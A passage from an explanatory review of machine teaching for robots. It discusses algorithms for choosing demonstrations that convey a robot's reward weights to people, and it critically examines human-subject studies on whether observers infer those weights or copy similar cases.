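Adding up these improvements over a sequence cancels the intermediate beliefs, leaving log bₙ₊₁(θ*) − log b₁(θ*). In the mud example, the observer who allowed for slips gave the true value a probability of 0.33 at the start, 0.37 after A and 0.51 after B. The improvements are 0.12 and 0.31, and their sum, 0.43, is the difference between the logs of the final and starting beliefs. The starting belief is fixed, so the teacher only needs to maximise the final one.

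Under this target, an observer's score doesn't depend on how close their wrong guesses are to the true weights. An observer who puts 10% of their belief on the true weights and 90% on almost identical ones would predict nearly every drive correctly, but would get the same score as one whose other 90% was on very wrong weights.

### Choosing one example at a time

There are about 5 × 10³⁶ ways to choose ten environments from the 21,216 in the driving simulator, so nobody can try them all. Huang and colleagues use a *greedy* algorithm, which picks the best next example without planning further ahead:

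1. Start with the observer's prior over a set of candidate weights.
2. For each environment, take the robot's optimal trajectory and calculate how much probability the observer would give to the true weights after seeing it.
3. Add the environment with the highest result to the lesson, and update the model of the observer's belief.
4. Repeat until the lesson contains ten examples, or until no environment would raise the probability any further.

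That takes at most ten passes through the list. Producing a lesson took under a minute for each learner model, with the trajectories and the distances between them computed beforehand.

Greedy selection can go wrong because it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose there are six wrong candidates besides the true weights, and the teacher has time for two examples.

| Environment | Wrong candidates it rules out |
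|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 2, 5 |
| Z | 3, 4, 6 |

The greedy algorithm picks X first because X rules out the most wrong candidates. Adding Y or Z then rules out only one more, so one wrong candidate remains and the observer assigns 50% probability to the true objective. Y and Z together would have ruled out all six wrong candidates.

For learner models that eliminate candidates, there is a limit to how poorly greedy choice can do. If the observer starts with a uniform prior, their belief in the true weights is 1 divided by the number of candidates left, so raising it means eliminating as many candidates as possible. An environment rules out the same candidates whenever the observer sees it, but earlier examples may already have ruled out some of them, so seeing it later can add less but never more. Functions with these diminishing returns are called *submodular*. If such a function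 also never decreases, a standard theorem guarantees that greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would achieve. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their algorithm as near-optimal for elimination models.

But the 63% applies to the number of candidates eliminated, and the observer's belief in the true weights can fall much further short of the best possible. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the ideal lesson eliminates the 999 wrong ones, which makes the observer certain. The theorem guarantees only that a greedy lesson will eliminate 632. That could leave 368 candidates, with the observer giving the true weights a probability under 0.3%. Greedy algorithms often do far better than their guarantee, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the observer will end up nearly certain of the true weights.

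The guarantee doesn't apply to models with gradual down-weighting, because an extra example can lower the observer's belief in the true value. In the mud example, a second copy of A would lower it from 0.37 to 0.35. The greedy algorithm wouldn't choose that copy, but the theorem's assumptions still fail.

### Teaching machines with few demonstrations

Cakmak and Lopes (2012) also chose demonstrations greedily, to teach a machine that runs exact IRL. According to Brown and Niekum, their method samples random points in the space of weights and counts how many satisfy the half-space constraints from every demonstration so far, which gives an estimate of the volume of the region that remains possible. It then adds the demonstration that shrinks this volume most, and stops once the volume falls below a threshold.

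Brown and Niekum found that a small volume doesn't ensure that the learner will behave well, so the teacher has to tune the threshold for each task. If it's too low, the method never stops, and if it's too high, the learner gets too few demonstrations. They also found that estimating volume from random points fails when there are many weights.

Ties can make the method stop too early. Suppose that, for the delivery robot, crossing the mud is exactly as bad as taking four extra steps, so that in B the routes through and around the mud are equally good. If the teacher shows both routes, the learner can conclude that they are tied, and the half-spaces overlap only on a flat surface. That surface has zero volume, so the method stops as if the learner knew everything, even though the learner may know nothing about other weights the robot might have, such as one for recharging its battery.

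Brown and Niekum set a different target. They look for the fewest demonstrations after which the learner's policy earns nearly as much as the teacher's, judged by the teacher's reward function:

Loss = w*ᵀ(μ* − μ̂)

Here w* is the teacher's weights, and μ* and μ̂ are the expected feature totals under the teacher's policy and the learner's policy. This target does not penalise a learner for slightly wrong weights if they lead to the same behaviour as the correct ones.

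The method chooses demonstrations by treating the task as *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the constraints that define the behaviour equivalence class of the teacher's whole policy, and each possible demonstration covers some of them. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints. Once every constraint is covered, any weights that the learner could still hold make the teacher's policy optimal. The one exception is a reward that is the same in every state, because it makes every policy optimal. The method doesn't require estimating volumes, and it handles ties.

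The greedy step only approximates the minimum. A related kind of learner uses *behaviour cloning*, which means it copies a teacher's choices without inferring a reward function. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest teaching set for a simple learner of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper also gives an efficient approximation.

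Brown and Niekum chose demonstrations within a single environment, as did most later work on teaching machine learners. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that one environment can leave a reward function ambiguous however much feedback the learner gets. A learner infers weights by comparing the features of possible trajectories, so it can't learn the weight on a feature that is the same in all of them. For example, it couldn't infer the weight on closeness from a thousand drives on an empty road.

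Their algorithm first chooses environments that together expose as many different constraints as possible, then chooses the feedback to give in each. They tested it on two families of 50 small grid worlds, holding back ten worlds from each family for testing. In the held-out worlds, the learner had zero regret in the simpler family and almost none in the other, where the robot has to avoid lava. With the same budget, spreading feedback at random over the environments left more regret in both families.

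They also compared demonstrations with other feedback, such as telling the learner which of two trajectories is better. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, because each one implies many comparisons. With unlimited feedback, direct comparisons were more informative, because they can rank any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places.

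These results support choosing environments deliberately, but only for learners that extract every constraint from what they see. The shortest lesson for such a machine could be a poor one for a person, who may need to see the same point several times.

### The driving experiment

Huang and colleagues used a simulated highway with three lanes and one other car to test environment selection on people. The robot car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge right or to drive on. Varying this goal and the other car's lane, distance and speed gives the 21,216 environments. In two thirds of them (14,144), the robot car can reach its goal without interacting with the other car. The rest belong to three classes, each with two possible strategies.

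| Class | Environments | Situation | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | The other car is in the lane that the robot car wants | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | The other car is in front | Stay behind it, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | The other car is close behind | Change lanes, or speed up |

The reward function used the five features from the start of the report. Its weights were −64 for closeness to the other car, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for departure from the initial speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from the goal. Closeness is on a different scale from the other four features, so its large weight doesn't necessarily mean the car is timid. Huang and colleagues describe the car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance. The teaching algorithm had to distinguish these weights from 1,000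 randomly sampled candidates.

The first experiments used simulated learners. The lesson for a learner that does exact inference was the single drive that rules out every wrong candidate. This learner also identified the true weights from every other lesson, including a random one, which suggests that exact inference is a poor model of people. Simulated learners with the approximate models learned very little from the random lesson. Lessons designed for a learner who judges by Euclidean distance (how far apart two trajectories are on the road) also worked fairly well for other kinds of learners.

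The researchers then recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them among six lessons. One lesson assumed exact inference, and each of the others assumed one of the five approximate models. At the end, participants had to name the car's two possible goals. The researchers excluded the 30 who couldn't, which left 161.

After watching the examples, each participant faced six new environments, one for each strategy in the three informative classes. In each environment they saw four trajectories, two for each strategy, picked the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong, so confident mistakes scored lowest. A score around zero is better than chance, because a person who guessed every time with a confidence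 of 4 would be wrong three times in four and average −2.

The Euclidean models did best and the reward-based ones worst, although the effect of the distance measure was only marginal (p = .07). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below .05. Whether the model eliminated candidates or gradually down-weighted them made no significant difference. The best model combined Euclidean distance with elimination, and people who saw its examples scored significantly higher than those who saw the single example chosen for an exact learner (p = .025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference.

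Huang and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance worked because people judge whether a drive fits a driving style by how it looks, and can't easily work out how much reward it would earn. But people still notice differences within a strategy, such as whether a car merging behind another leaves plenty of room or almost touches it.

The p = .025 result is weaker than it appears, because Huang and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best of five models and to test it against exact inference. Even if all five were equally good, one would score highest by luck, and its average would overstate its quality. A rough correction multiplies the p-value by five, for the five candidates, and gives .125. Testing the chosen model on new participants would have been cleaner. The simulations offer some independent support, since the Euclidean models already looked the most robust in them.

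The analysis of the distance measures also contains a small error. Huang and colleagues report the result as F(2, 163), but the second number should be smaller than the number of participants, and only 161 were left. This doesn't affect the conclusion much, because the result was not significant.

A more practical baseline is a person who watches the car in whatever situations come up. Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, of whom 28 passed the attention check, and showed them the car in eight random environments. Examples chosen with the Euclidean elimination model led to higher scores than this baseline, but not significantly (p = .23). The single example chosen for exact inference seemed to do worse than the random environments. By this comparison, the experiment had not yet shown that chosen examples teach people better than random ones.

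The baseline was demanding in some respects. It had eight examples, as many as the longest of the other lessons, and on average two or three of eight random environments would involve an interaction with the other car, whereas an hour on a quiet road might include none. But everyone in the baseline saw the same random sequence, so its score depended partly on which sequence was chosen. To avoid an unusually good or bad one, the researchers generated 1,000 sequences, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact learner, and used the middle one. If an exact learner can work out the weights from most random sequences, however, most of the sequences tie, and the middle one could still be unusually good or bad for a person.

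The number of examples in a lesson had almost no correlation with how well people did (r = .03). Huang and colleagues conclude that the quality of examples matters more than the quantity. That seems reasonable for lessons of one to eight drives, but they didn't vary the number of examples independently of how the algorithm chose them, so we can't tell from this result whether more examples of the same quality would help.

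### Showing both strategies

Huang and colleagues found that people did well on strategies they had already seen. But people who had seen only one of the two strategies in a class, such as cutting in ahead, did worse on tests of the other than people who had seen neither. They seemed to assume that the car would always cut in. An ideal Bayesian observer might have been able to infer from one clear example of cutting in when the car would merge behind instead. The participants apparently needed to see both, which suggests that they weren't reasoning only about the reward function.

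To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted "helpful" examples for each test. If a lesson included the strategy in the test, its count was the number of times that strategy appeared. Otherwise, it was minus the number of examples of the opposite strategy. For example, a lesson with three drives where the car cut in and none where it merged behind would count as 3 for a cutting-in test and −3 for a merging-behind test. The count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = .83).

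This correlation is somewhat weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Huang and colleagues defined the count after noticing the pattern, then calculated the correlation on the same answers. They also used average scores for each lesson and test. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so the correlation for individual participants would probably be lower. Still, a correlation of .83 is unlikely to be an accident, and it gave them a hypothesis to test on new people.

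They therefore changed the algorithm to ensure *coverage*, which means that the lesson includes every strategy the car can use. The new version maximises

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + λ × (number of strategies shown)

In this formula, λ is a switch and is unrelated to the observer's strictness. It stays at 0 as long as another example would noticeably raise the observer's belief in the true weights. Once no example would, λ changes to 1, and the algorithm adds the most informative example it can find of each missing strategy.

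Huang and colleagues tested coverage in a second study with 63 new participants, 53 of whom passed the attention check. Some saw examples from the Euclidean elimination model with coverage added. Others saw eight random environments, one for each strategy, including two strategies for environments where the other car doesn't matter. The study compared both groups with the people who had seen the original random sequence.

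| Lesson | Compared with random examples |
|---|---|
| Euclidean elimination model alone | p = .23 |
| Coverage alone | p = .159 |
| Model and coverage together | p = .049 |

The combination scored highest of all the lessons and was the only one to beat random examples significantly. Huang and colleagues conclude that both parts are useful, but acknowledge that the result is significant only before correction for multiple tests. Multiplying the p-value of .049 by three, for the three comparisons in the table, gives about .15.

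The table also can't show that the combination is better than either part alone. One lesson beat random examples by just enough to be statistically significant and the other two did not, but the differences between the three lessons could still be due to chance. Settling that would take a direct comparison. The closest available is an analysis of all four groups together, which tested whether coverage helped overall and reported F(1, 107) = 1.82, p = .07. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because an F of 1.82 with those group sizes corresponds to a p-value of about .18, and a p-value of .07 would need an F of about 3.3. Huang's dissertation, which incorporates the conference and journal papers, repeats both numbers unchanged. If the F is right, the second study offers little evidence that coverage helped overall, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the pattern in the first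 study.

The test's design also affects how much coverage seems to matter, because each strategy appeared equally often. A participant who believed that the car always cuts in would be wrong in half of the merging tests. On a real road, the car might merge behind only once in fifty merges, so the same belief would rarely lead to a wrong prediction. But a passenger who has never seen the car brake hard to merge behind is most likely to be frightened when it does, and an unusual strategy may be worth showing for that reason alone.

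Participants in both studies all learned about the same car with the same weights. A more timid car would behave differently in many of the 21,216 environments, and the algorithm would choose different examples to teach its objective. Only a study with several different cars could show whether the Euclidean model would still perform best or whether coverage would still help.

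## How people generalise from what a robot does

In the driving experiment, people who had only seen the car cut in ahead of others seemed to expect it to cut in every time. People are more likely to make this mistake if they recall what the car did in a similar situation and expect the same again than if they work out its trade-offs. Teachers who choose demonstrations to convey reward weights usually assume that people infer the weights through something like IRL and then use them to plan. If people instead expect the robot to repeat what it did before, demonstrations chosen for IRL may be the wrong ones to show them.

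The two kinds of learner can disagree about what a robot will do. Suppose the delivery robot has gone round the mud in A and crossed it in B, and now comes to two mud squares in a row with a four-step detour around both. Someone who has inferred that crossing a mud square is as bad as taking between two and four extra steps will predict the detour, because crossing both squares would be as bad as taking four to eight. Someone who copies may notice that the layout looks like B, where the detour was also four steps long, and predict that the robot will cross. The robot will go round, so a teacher whose pupil copies needs to show them this layout as well.

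### The case for inference

Even infants treat behaviour as aimed at something. Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues found that infants between six and twelve months old expect a moving two-dimensional shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal, even after its surroundings change. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children assume that people plan their actions to maximise utility, counting both costs and rewards.

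*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this idea into a model of adult observers. The model uses Bayes' rule as in the mud example, but with a goal instead of a set of weights. It assumes that the observer expects an agent to choose efficient moves most of the time.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall blocked the direct way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation stopped before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The wall, the path, the stopping point and the position of C varied across the 99 animations.

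People drew different conclusions from the same path depending on whether the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid, an alien that went round it could have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely. When a gap offered a short cut to B, people who saw the alien go round thought B much less likely, since an alien that wanted B would have gone through.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model gets this result. Suppose going round the wall adds three steps to a trip to B and none to a trip to A, and the observer uses the same exponential rule as in the mud example. The observer then expects an alien heading for B to go round about 5% of the time, and one heading for A to go round half the time. If A and B are the only possible goals and equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees the alien go round gives A a probability of 91%. If the wall has no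 gap, the alien has to go round whichever goal it wants, so the observer learns nothing.

Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with four models. In the first, the alien keeps one goal throughout. In the second, it can change its goal on the way, and in the third, it can visit somewhere else first. The fourth is a rule of thumb that picks whichever goal the alien has just moved towards. The model with changing goals fitted best in this experiment. Its advantage over the rule of thumb suggests that people were using more of the path than the latest step. But in the best-fitting version of that model, the alien had a one in four chance of changing its goal after each move, so recent moves counted for more than early ones. If people also allow for a robot changing its goal, they will give more weight to the last demonstration in a lesson than to the first, whereas the formula for learning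 reward weights treats them all as evidence about the same fixed objective.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews later experiments in which adults, children and infants took account of an agent's goals, the effort its actions took and what it could see. Some psychologists have concluded that ordinary people reason about others as if those others were maximising utility. Roboticists have drawn on this research. Lee and colleagues, for example, cite Jara-Ettinger's 2019 article *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* when they assume that human observers use something like IRL.

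This is good evidence that people can infer goals, but inferring a robot's objective is harder. Ho and Griffiths point out that the psychologists' models usually represent goals as distinct things an agent might want, while engineers often represent them as weights on continuous features. Deciding that the alien wants B is easier than working out that a robot will take two extra steps to avoid mud but not four.

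Participants in the maze experiment also couldn't answer by copying the alien's last action, because they were asked where it was going. Someone watching a robot has to predict what it will do in a new place, and might do so without thinking about its objective. Baker and colleagues did ask for predictions in their third experiment, but the maze and the goal stayed the same from one observation to the next, so remembering the earlier path could have helped. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already shown in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) that their model can predict what an agent will do when its surroundings change, but this doesn't establish whether people reason that way about a robot's trade-offs.

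### Copying the most similar case

Psychologists have evidence for copying too. In exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978, people classify a new object by its similarity to objects they remember. People also sometimes choose their own actions by recalling what they did before in the same situation instead of making a new plan. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues reasoned that people might predict a machine's actions in the same way, and compared copying with IRL in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019).

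Lage and colleagues began with two simulated learners. The IRL learner inferred a reward function by the maximum-entropy method and then planned with it. The copier connected states according to their similarity and spread the demonstrated actions along these connections, without using a reward function. An unfamiliar state therefore received the action the agent had taken in similar states. Lage and colleagues chose demonstrations for the IRL learner with Brown and Niekum's set-cover method. For the copier, they repeatedly added the example that would most reduce its mistakes on unseen states.

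The learners faced three tasks. One was a 9-by-9 grid in which each of five tile colours carried a reward between −100 and 100. Another was a small version of Pac-Man. The third was a medical simulator in which an agent reads six measurements from an HIV patient and decides whether to give each of two drugs. When each learner got lessons made for it, the IRL learner made more accurate predictions in the grid, and the copier made more accurate ones in the other two tasks. Lessons made for the other learner usually led to much worse predictions, and never to clearly better ones.

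Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk for the grid and HIV tasks. Each person saw one kind of lesson for one task and predicted what the agent would do in nine new states. The researchers had picked lessons and questions on which the simulated learners differed sharply. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task and lesson | Simulated copier | Simulated IRL learner | People |
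|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, lesson for copiers | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, lesson for IRL | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, lesson for copiers | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, lesson for IRL | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would score 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid.

In the HIV task, most people copied. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% described something like looking for the most similar set of blood tests, and only one person described reasoning about what the treatment was for. People who saw the lesson for copiers also did significantly better than people who saw the other lesson (p < .001).

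However, the HIV task made inference very difficult. Planning requires knowing what each action will lead to, and participants had no practical way to work out how a drug would change six measurements whose names the researchers had disguised. Lage and colleagues included the task partly because they expected this difficulty to discourage IRL. The result shows that people copy when they can't plan, but they may behave differently when they can.

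In the grid, where it is easy to see where each move leads, 27% of people (20) described something like IRL and 15% (11) described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of lesson made no significant difference. Those who described IRL predicted 66% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described copying. Inferring the reward may have helped them, but people who have found the right rule will also find it easier to describe, so part of the gap could come from sorting people by their descriptions.

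No mixture of simulated IRL learners and copiers would produce the scores that people got in the grid. A group would need about 29% IRL learners to average 37% after the lesson for IRL, but about 71% to average 38% after the lesson for copiers. People were doing something that neither model captures. One likely reason is that they paid attention to different features. Some thought the agent was heading for a particular part of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour.

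### What people write about their reasoning

Two later studies found more signs of inference. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) taught people about agents in small grids, including a version of the delivery robot, and invited comments. Two coders sorted the 47 relevant comments. One classed 25 as resembling IRL and 7 as resembling copying, while the other counted 27 and 9. Each found the rest unclear. The coders agreed fairly well but far from completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance agreement is corrected for.

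IRL made up 32% of the comment classifications in the first of the paper's two experiments, where people saw two or three demonstrations per task, and 68% in the second, where they saw five. Four of the 15 people who left more than one comment appeared to change their approach during the study. Perhaps people start by matching examples and begin to look for reasons once they have seen enough of them, which would fit Lage and colleagues' suggestion about familiarity. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and the people who chose to comment may not be typical.

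*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) reports a thesis study in which 25 of the 39 participants had to write explanations. Two coders sorted the resulting 363 explanations by type, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.63. Narayan then classed each of the 25 participants by the type they used most often. Fifteen mainly reasoned about rewards and costs, four mostly restated the task, three mostly wrote about how well they understood it, two mainly referred back to demonstrations, and one fitted no category.

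Narayan sees this as support for the assumption that people use IRL, and it is some evidence for that, at least for small grids. But 15 out of 25 is compatible with a true share between about 40% and 77%. Asking people to justify a prediction may also lead them to look for reasons they wouldn't otherwise have considered. The other 14 participants wrote no explanations, so we don't know whether they reasoned the same way. People who reasoned about rewards tended to predict the robot better, but there were only two copiers to compare them with, so the difference is weak evidence.

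### When the most informative demonstrations don't help

A person can reason about rewards and still learn much less from a demonstration than an exact IRL learner would. In their first experiment in 2021, Lee and colleagues showed 54 people demonstrations with low, medium or maximum information, measured by how far each narrowed the range of possible weights. Everyone saw the same number of demonstrations in a given task. People then predicted the agent's best route correctly 67% of the time after low-information demonstrations, 65% after medium and 61% after maximum. These differences weren't significant, but they were in the opposite direction to what IRL predicts. People also rated the maximally informative demonstrations as the least informative.

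Exact IRL can learn from a demonstration that depends on several close comparisons at once, but a person may notice only that the robot took a strange route. The researchers therefore tried *scaffolding*, a term from education for giving learners extra structure at first and then making the task harder. In the second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per task. One group saw them go from easy to hard, another saw them go from hard to easy, and a third saw only hard ones.

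Order made almost no difference, and neither did scaffolding overall (p = .98). On the hardest tests, people who had seen only hard demonstrations scored 46%, compared with 34% for those who had worked up from easy ones (p = .05). People who had seen a mixture did slightly but not significantly better on easy and medium tests. Lee and colleagues point out that people seemed to do best on tests that resembled their lessons, as you would expect if some of them were copying.

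The appearance of the demonstrations had a clearer effect. In one version of the lessons, the researchers removed mud that had no bearing on the route and kept consecutive demonstrations as similar as possible, so that a single new mud patch might be the only visible reason for a change in behaviour. In another version, they did the reverse. On the hardest tests, people scored 45% after the first version and 31% after the second (p < .001). Irrelevant mud would not hinder an exact IRL learner, which would simply compare the rewards of the available routes, but people first have to work out which objects matter.

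### What the observer already expects

How much a demonstration teaches also depends on what the observer expected to see. In the mud example, an exact observer who sees B first raises their belief in the true cost from one third to one half. An exact observer who has already seen A goes from one half to certainty on seeing B. Neither learns anything from seeing B again.

For a real person, it is useful to compare the robot's route with the one they would have predicted. Someone who concluded from A that the robot avoids mud however long the detour will expect a detour in B, so the straight path will surprise them. Someone who thinks that the robot treats mud as hardly worse than a step will expect the straight path. They are just as wrong about the mud, but they won't find that out from B.

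People may also have expectations about the teacher. Ho and Griffiths describe someone teaching the idea of even numbers. The examples 2, 4, 6 work much better than 2, 2, 2, and better still when the learner knows that the teacher is trying to help. People who know that a teacher chose the robot's demonstrations might also learn more from them, as Brown and Niekum's machine learner did.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same three researchers as the scaffolding study, describes an attempt to use people's expectations about the robot. The method compares the robot's route with the routes a person would expect and picks the demonstration that would narrow the person's beliefs most. It then updates its estimate of those beliefs and repeats the process. The baseline was the researchers' earlier method, which uses standard IRL's one-action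 changes in place of the routes a person would expect.

The study analysed the answers of 212 people, who learned three tasks from five to seven demonstrations each. The researchers used the model of people's beliefs to sort the test questions by difficulty. A question was hard if few of the weights a person might still believe in led to the right answer. People got 86% of easy questions right, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, so the model was a good measure of difficulty.

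Choosing demonstrations to suit people's beliefs improved scores on hard tests (44%, compared with 37% for the baseline; p = .048) but lowered them on easy tests (83%, compared with 90%; p = .002). Overall, scores did not differ significantly (p = .49). People taught with the belief-aware method also reported more mental effort and replayed the demonstrations slightly more often. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have confused people by differing too much from what they expected.

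The results look different when we also split the participants by whether the lesson introduced the robot's trade-offs gradually. For half of them it did, beginning with demonstrations about only two features, such as mud and steps.

| How the researchers chose demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Baseline, gradual | 88% | 35% | 66% |
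| Belief-aware | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Belief-aware, gradual | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The whole loss on easy tests came from the belief-aware lessons that weren't gradual. When the lesson began with two features at a time, people did as well on easy tests as the baseline group. This fits the researchers' explanation, since a surprise is easier to understand when it can have only one cause. It also suggests that a teacher may be able to improve people's results on hard cases without worsening them on easy ones.

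That is only a suggestion, because the overall scores in the table didn't differ significantly (p = .12), and the gradual belief-aware lessons took the most mental effort. The belief-aware lessons without gradual introduction would have needed fewer demonstrations than the others, so in two of the three tasks the researchers made the method choose less informative ones to increase the number. This may have contributed to the poor result.

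### Testing people while they learn

A teacher who plans the whole lesson in advance has to guess what each person will take from it. If someone misunderstands the first demonstration, every later choice will rest on a wrong estimate of what they believe. In 2024, Lee and colleagues addressed this by adding tests to the lesson, so that the teacher could find out what the person had learned and respond. They call this closed-loop teaching. For the cost of mud, it works as follows:

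1. **Demonstration.** The robot shows behaviour that sets a lower limit on the cost, as in A, and then behaviour that sets an upper limit, as in B. Each demonstration adds one new piece of information.
2. **Test.** The person predicts the robot's route in a new layout. It looks different from the demonstrations and contains distracting objects, so that they can't succeed just by remembering a picture.
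3. **Feedback.** If the prediction is right, the person moves on to the next test or lesson. If it is wrong, the teacher immediately shows them how it differs from the robot's actual route.
4. **Remedial demonstration.** The teacher works out which constraint on the weights the wrong answer violated, and shows an uncluttered example of that constraint.
5. **Remedial test.** The person tries another cluttered layout that depends on the same point. If they fail again, they get only further tests with feedback until they succeed.

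The next lesson might cover the value of recharging the battery, and a later one might cover the trade-off between recharging, mud and steps. Throughout, the teacher uses a particle filter to estimate what the person believes, and uses that estimate to choose remedial examples the person is likely to find informative.

The experiment compared three versions, with 68 people in each after exclusions. One group watched a fixed sequence of demonstrations. Another also took tests and received feedback, but got no remedial teaching. The third went through the full loop. All three groups had the same median number of interactions, counting demonstrations and tests, so a longer lesson for the typical person doesn't explain the full loop's better results.

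Everyone then predicted the robot's route in six new layouts for each of two tasks. Average regret, the reward lost by taking the person's predicted route instead of the best one, was 0.42 after the fixed sequence and 0.24 after the full loop, a 43% reduction (p = .027). Most of the gain came from the harder task, where the robot must decide whether to fetch a skateboard that lowers the penalty for later steps. Regret on that task fell from 0.62 to 0.33 (p = .014).

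The result is among the better evidence that a teaching method can improve people's predictions of a robot's behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. The group with tests and feedback alone had an average regret of 0.29. This is more than two thirds of the way from the fixed-sequence group's average to the full-loop group's, though not significantly different from either. Predicting routes and seeing the corrections is good practice for an exam on predicting routes, and people who watched the fixed sequence had no such practice. Measuring how much the model of people's beliefs adds would require a group whose remedial examples were chosen without it.

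Lee and colleagues excluded two people, both from the full-loop group. One had passed every test and so received no remedial teaching, and the other had failed repeatedly and so needed unusually many interactions. Excluding the first probably made the full loop look slightly worse, and excluding the second probably made it look slightly better.

People who had been through the full loop didn't feel they understood the robot any better than the others did (p = .41), even though they predicted it better than people who saw the fixed sequence. In the skateboard task, people who took tests without remedial teaching found the lesson less usable than people who only watched. Some of them said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Pointing out someone's mistake without helping them understand it may be frustrating.

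Narayan's study examined whether two more ideas from education would improve the version with tests and feedback. A control group predicted the robot's routes as before. A second group also explained each prediction in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained a correct one. The wrong routes were the most common mistakes from Lee and colleagues' experiment. All 39 people took a test immediately, and 30 took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

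Narayan found no statistically significant support for any of the six hypotheses. Explaining errors didn't significantly improve the number of correct answers, the regret, or the change in either between the two tests. It also didn't significantly raise people's ratings of how much they had learned or how taxing they found the lesson. The abstract nevertheless states that viewing incorrect demonstrations and putting one's reasoning into words improves retention.

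The evidence for that claim is that the average number of correct answers rose between the tests in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .59 for correct answers and p = .23 for regret). The group that only explained its own predictions also lost five of its 13 members before the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps as many as 40. The study was too small to show whether the techniques work.

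### What the small grids leave out

In all three of Lee and colleagues' studies, people knew the features in advance and only had to work out how much each one mattered. In 2021, they also practised with an on-screen counter showing their reward as they moved. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that these introductions may have encouraged people to think in terms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), so the participants' comments that look like inference could partly reflect the instructions.

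Outside the laboratory, most of the difficulty may be in identifying which features affect the robot's behaviour. A passenger whose car slows down beside a row of parked vans doesn't know whether it is reacting to the vans, the narrow lane or the school across the road. The passenger can't infer how much weight the car gives each feature without some idea of what the features might be. Copying the car's behaviour from this street to a similar one doesn't avoid the problem, because the passenger still has to decide what makes the streets similar.

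Lee and colleagues and Narayan also replaced mud and other objects in their grids with coloured shapes, so that people could not rely on their everyday ideas about those objects. This makes the experiments cleaner, but a real passenger has years of experience with cars and strong opinions about how they should be driven. Those opinions could help them recognise a cautious car quickly, or lead them to see caution where there is none.

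It is also unclear whether people would copy or infer when watching a real robot. People in the 2021 and 2022 studies got fewer than half of the hard questions right, even though they only had to plan a route through a few squares. Calculating the best path through moving traffic is far harder, and that difficulty might push people towards copying, as it seems to have done in the HIV task. But traffic is also familiar, and Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity encourages inference. An experiment could test which method people use by including cases like the pair of mud squares, where copying and inference lead to different predictions, and by telling only some of the participants what the robot's features are.

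## What behaviour cannot reveal about an objective

Even someone who reasons perfectly and can watch a robot for as long as they like may not be able to work out its reward function. This is harmless when the reward functions they can't tell apart produce the same behaviour in every environment, but sometimes those functions produce different behaviour in the robot's next environment.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

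Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 for each step and 3 for each mud square, and its destination is six steps away. The direct route crosses one mud square and earns −9. An eight-step detour avoids the mud and earns −8, so the robot takes the detour. As with the car's weights, doubling both penalties wouldn't change its choice. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. They call it *representational unidentifiability*, because the reward functions are different ways of writing down the same incentives. Adding the same amount to every state's reward also makes no difference for the agents they study, which collect reward indefinitely. It would matter for the delivery robot, because its trip ends on arrival. If every step earned 2 more, the robot could increase its reward by wandering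 before it arrived.

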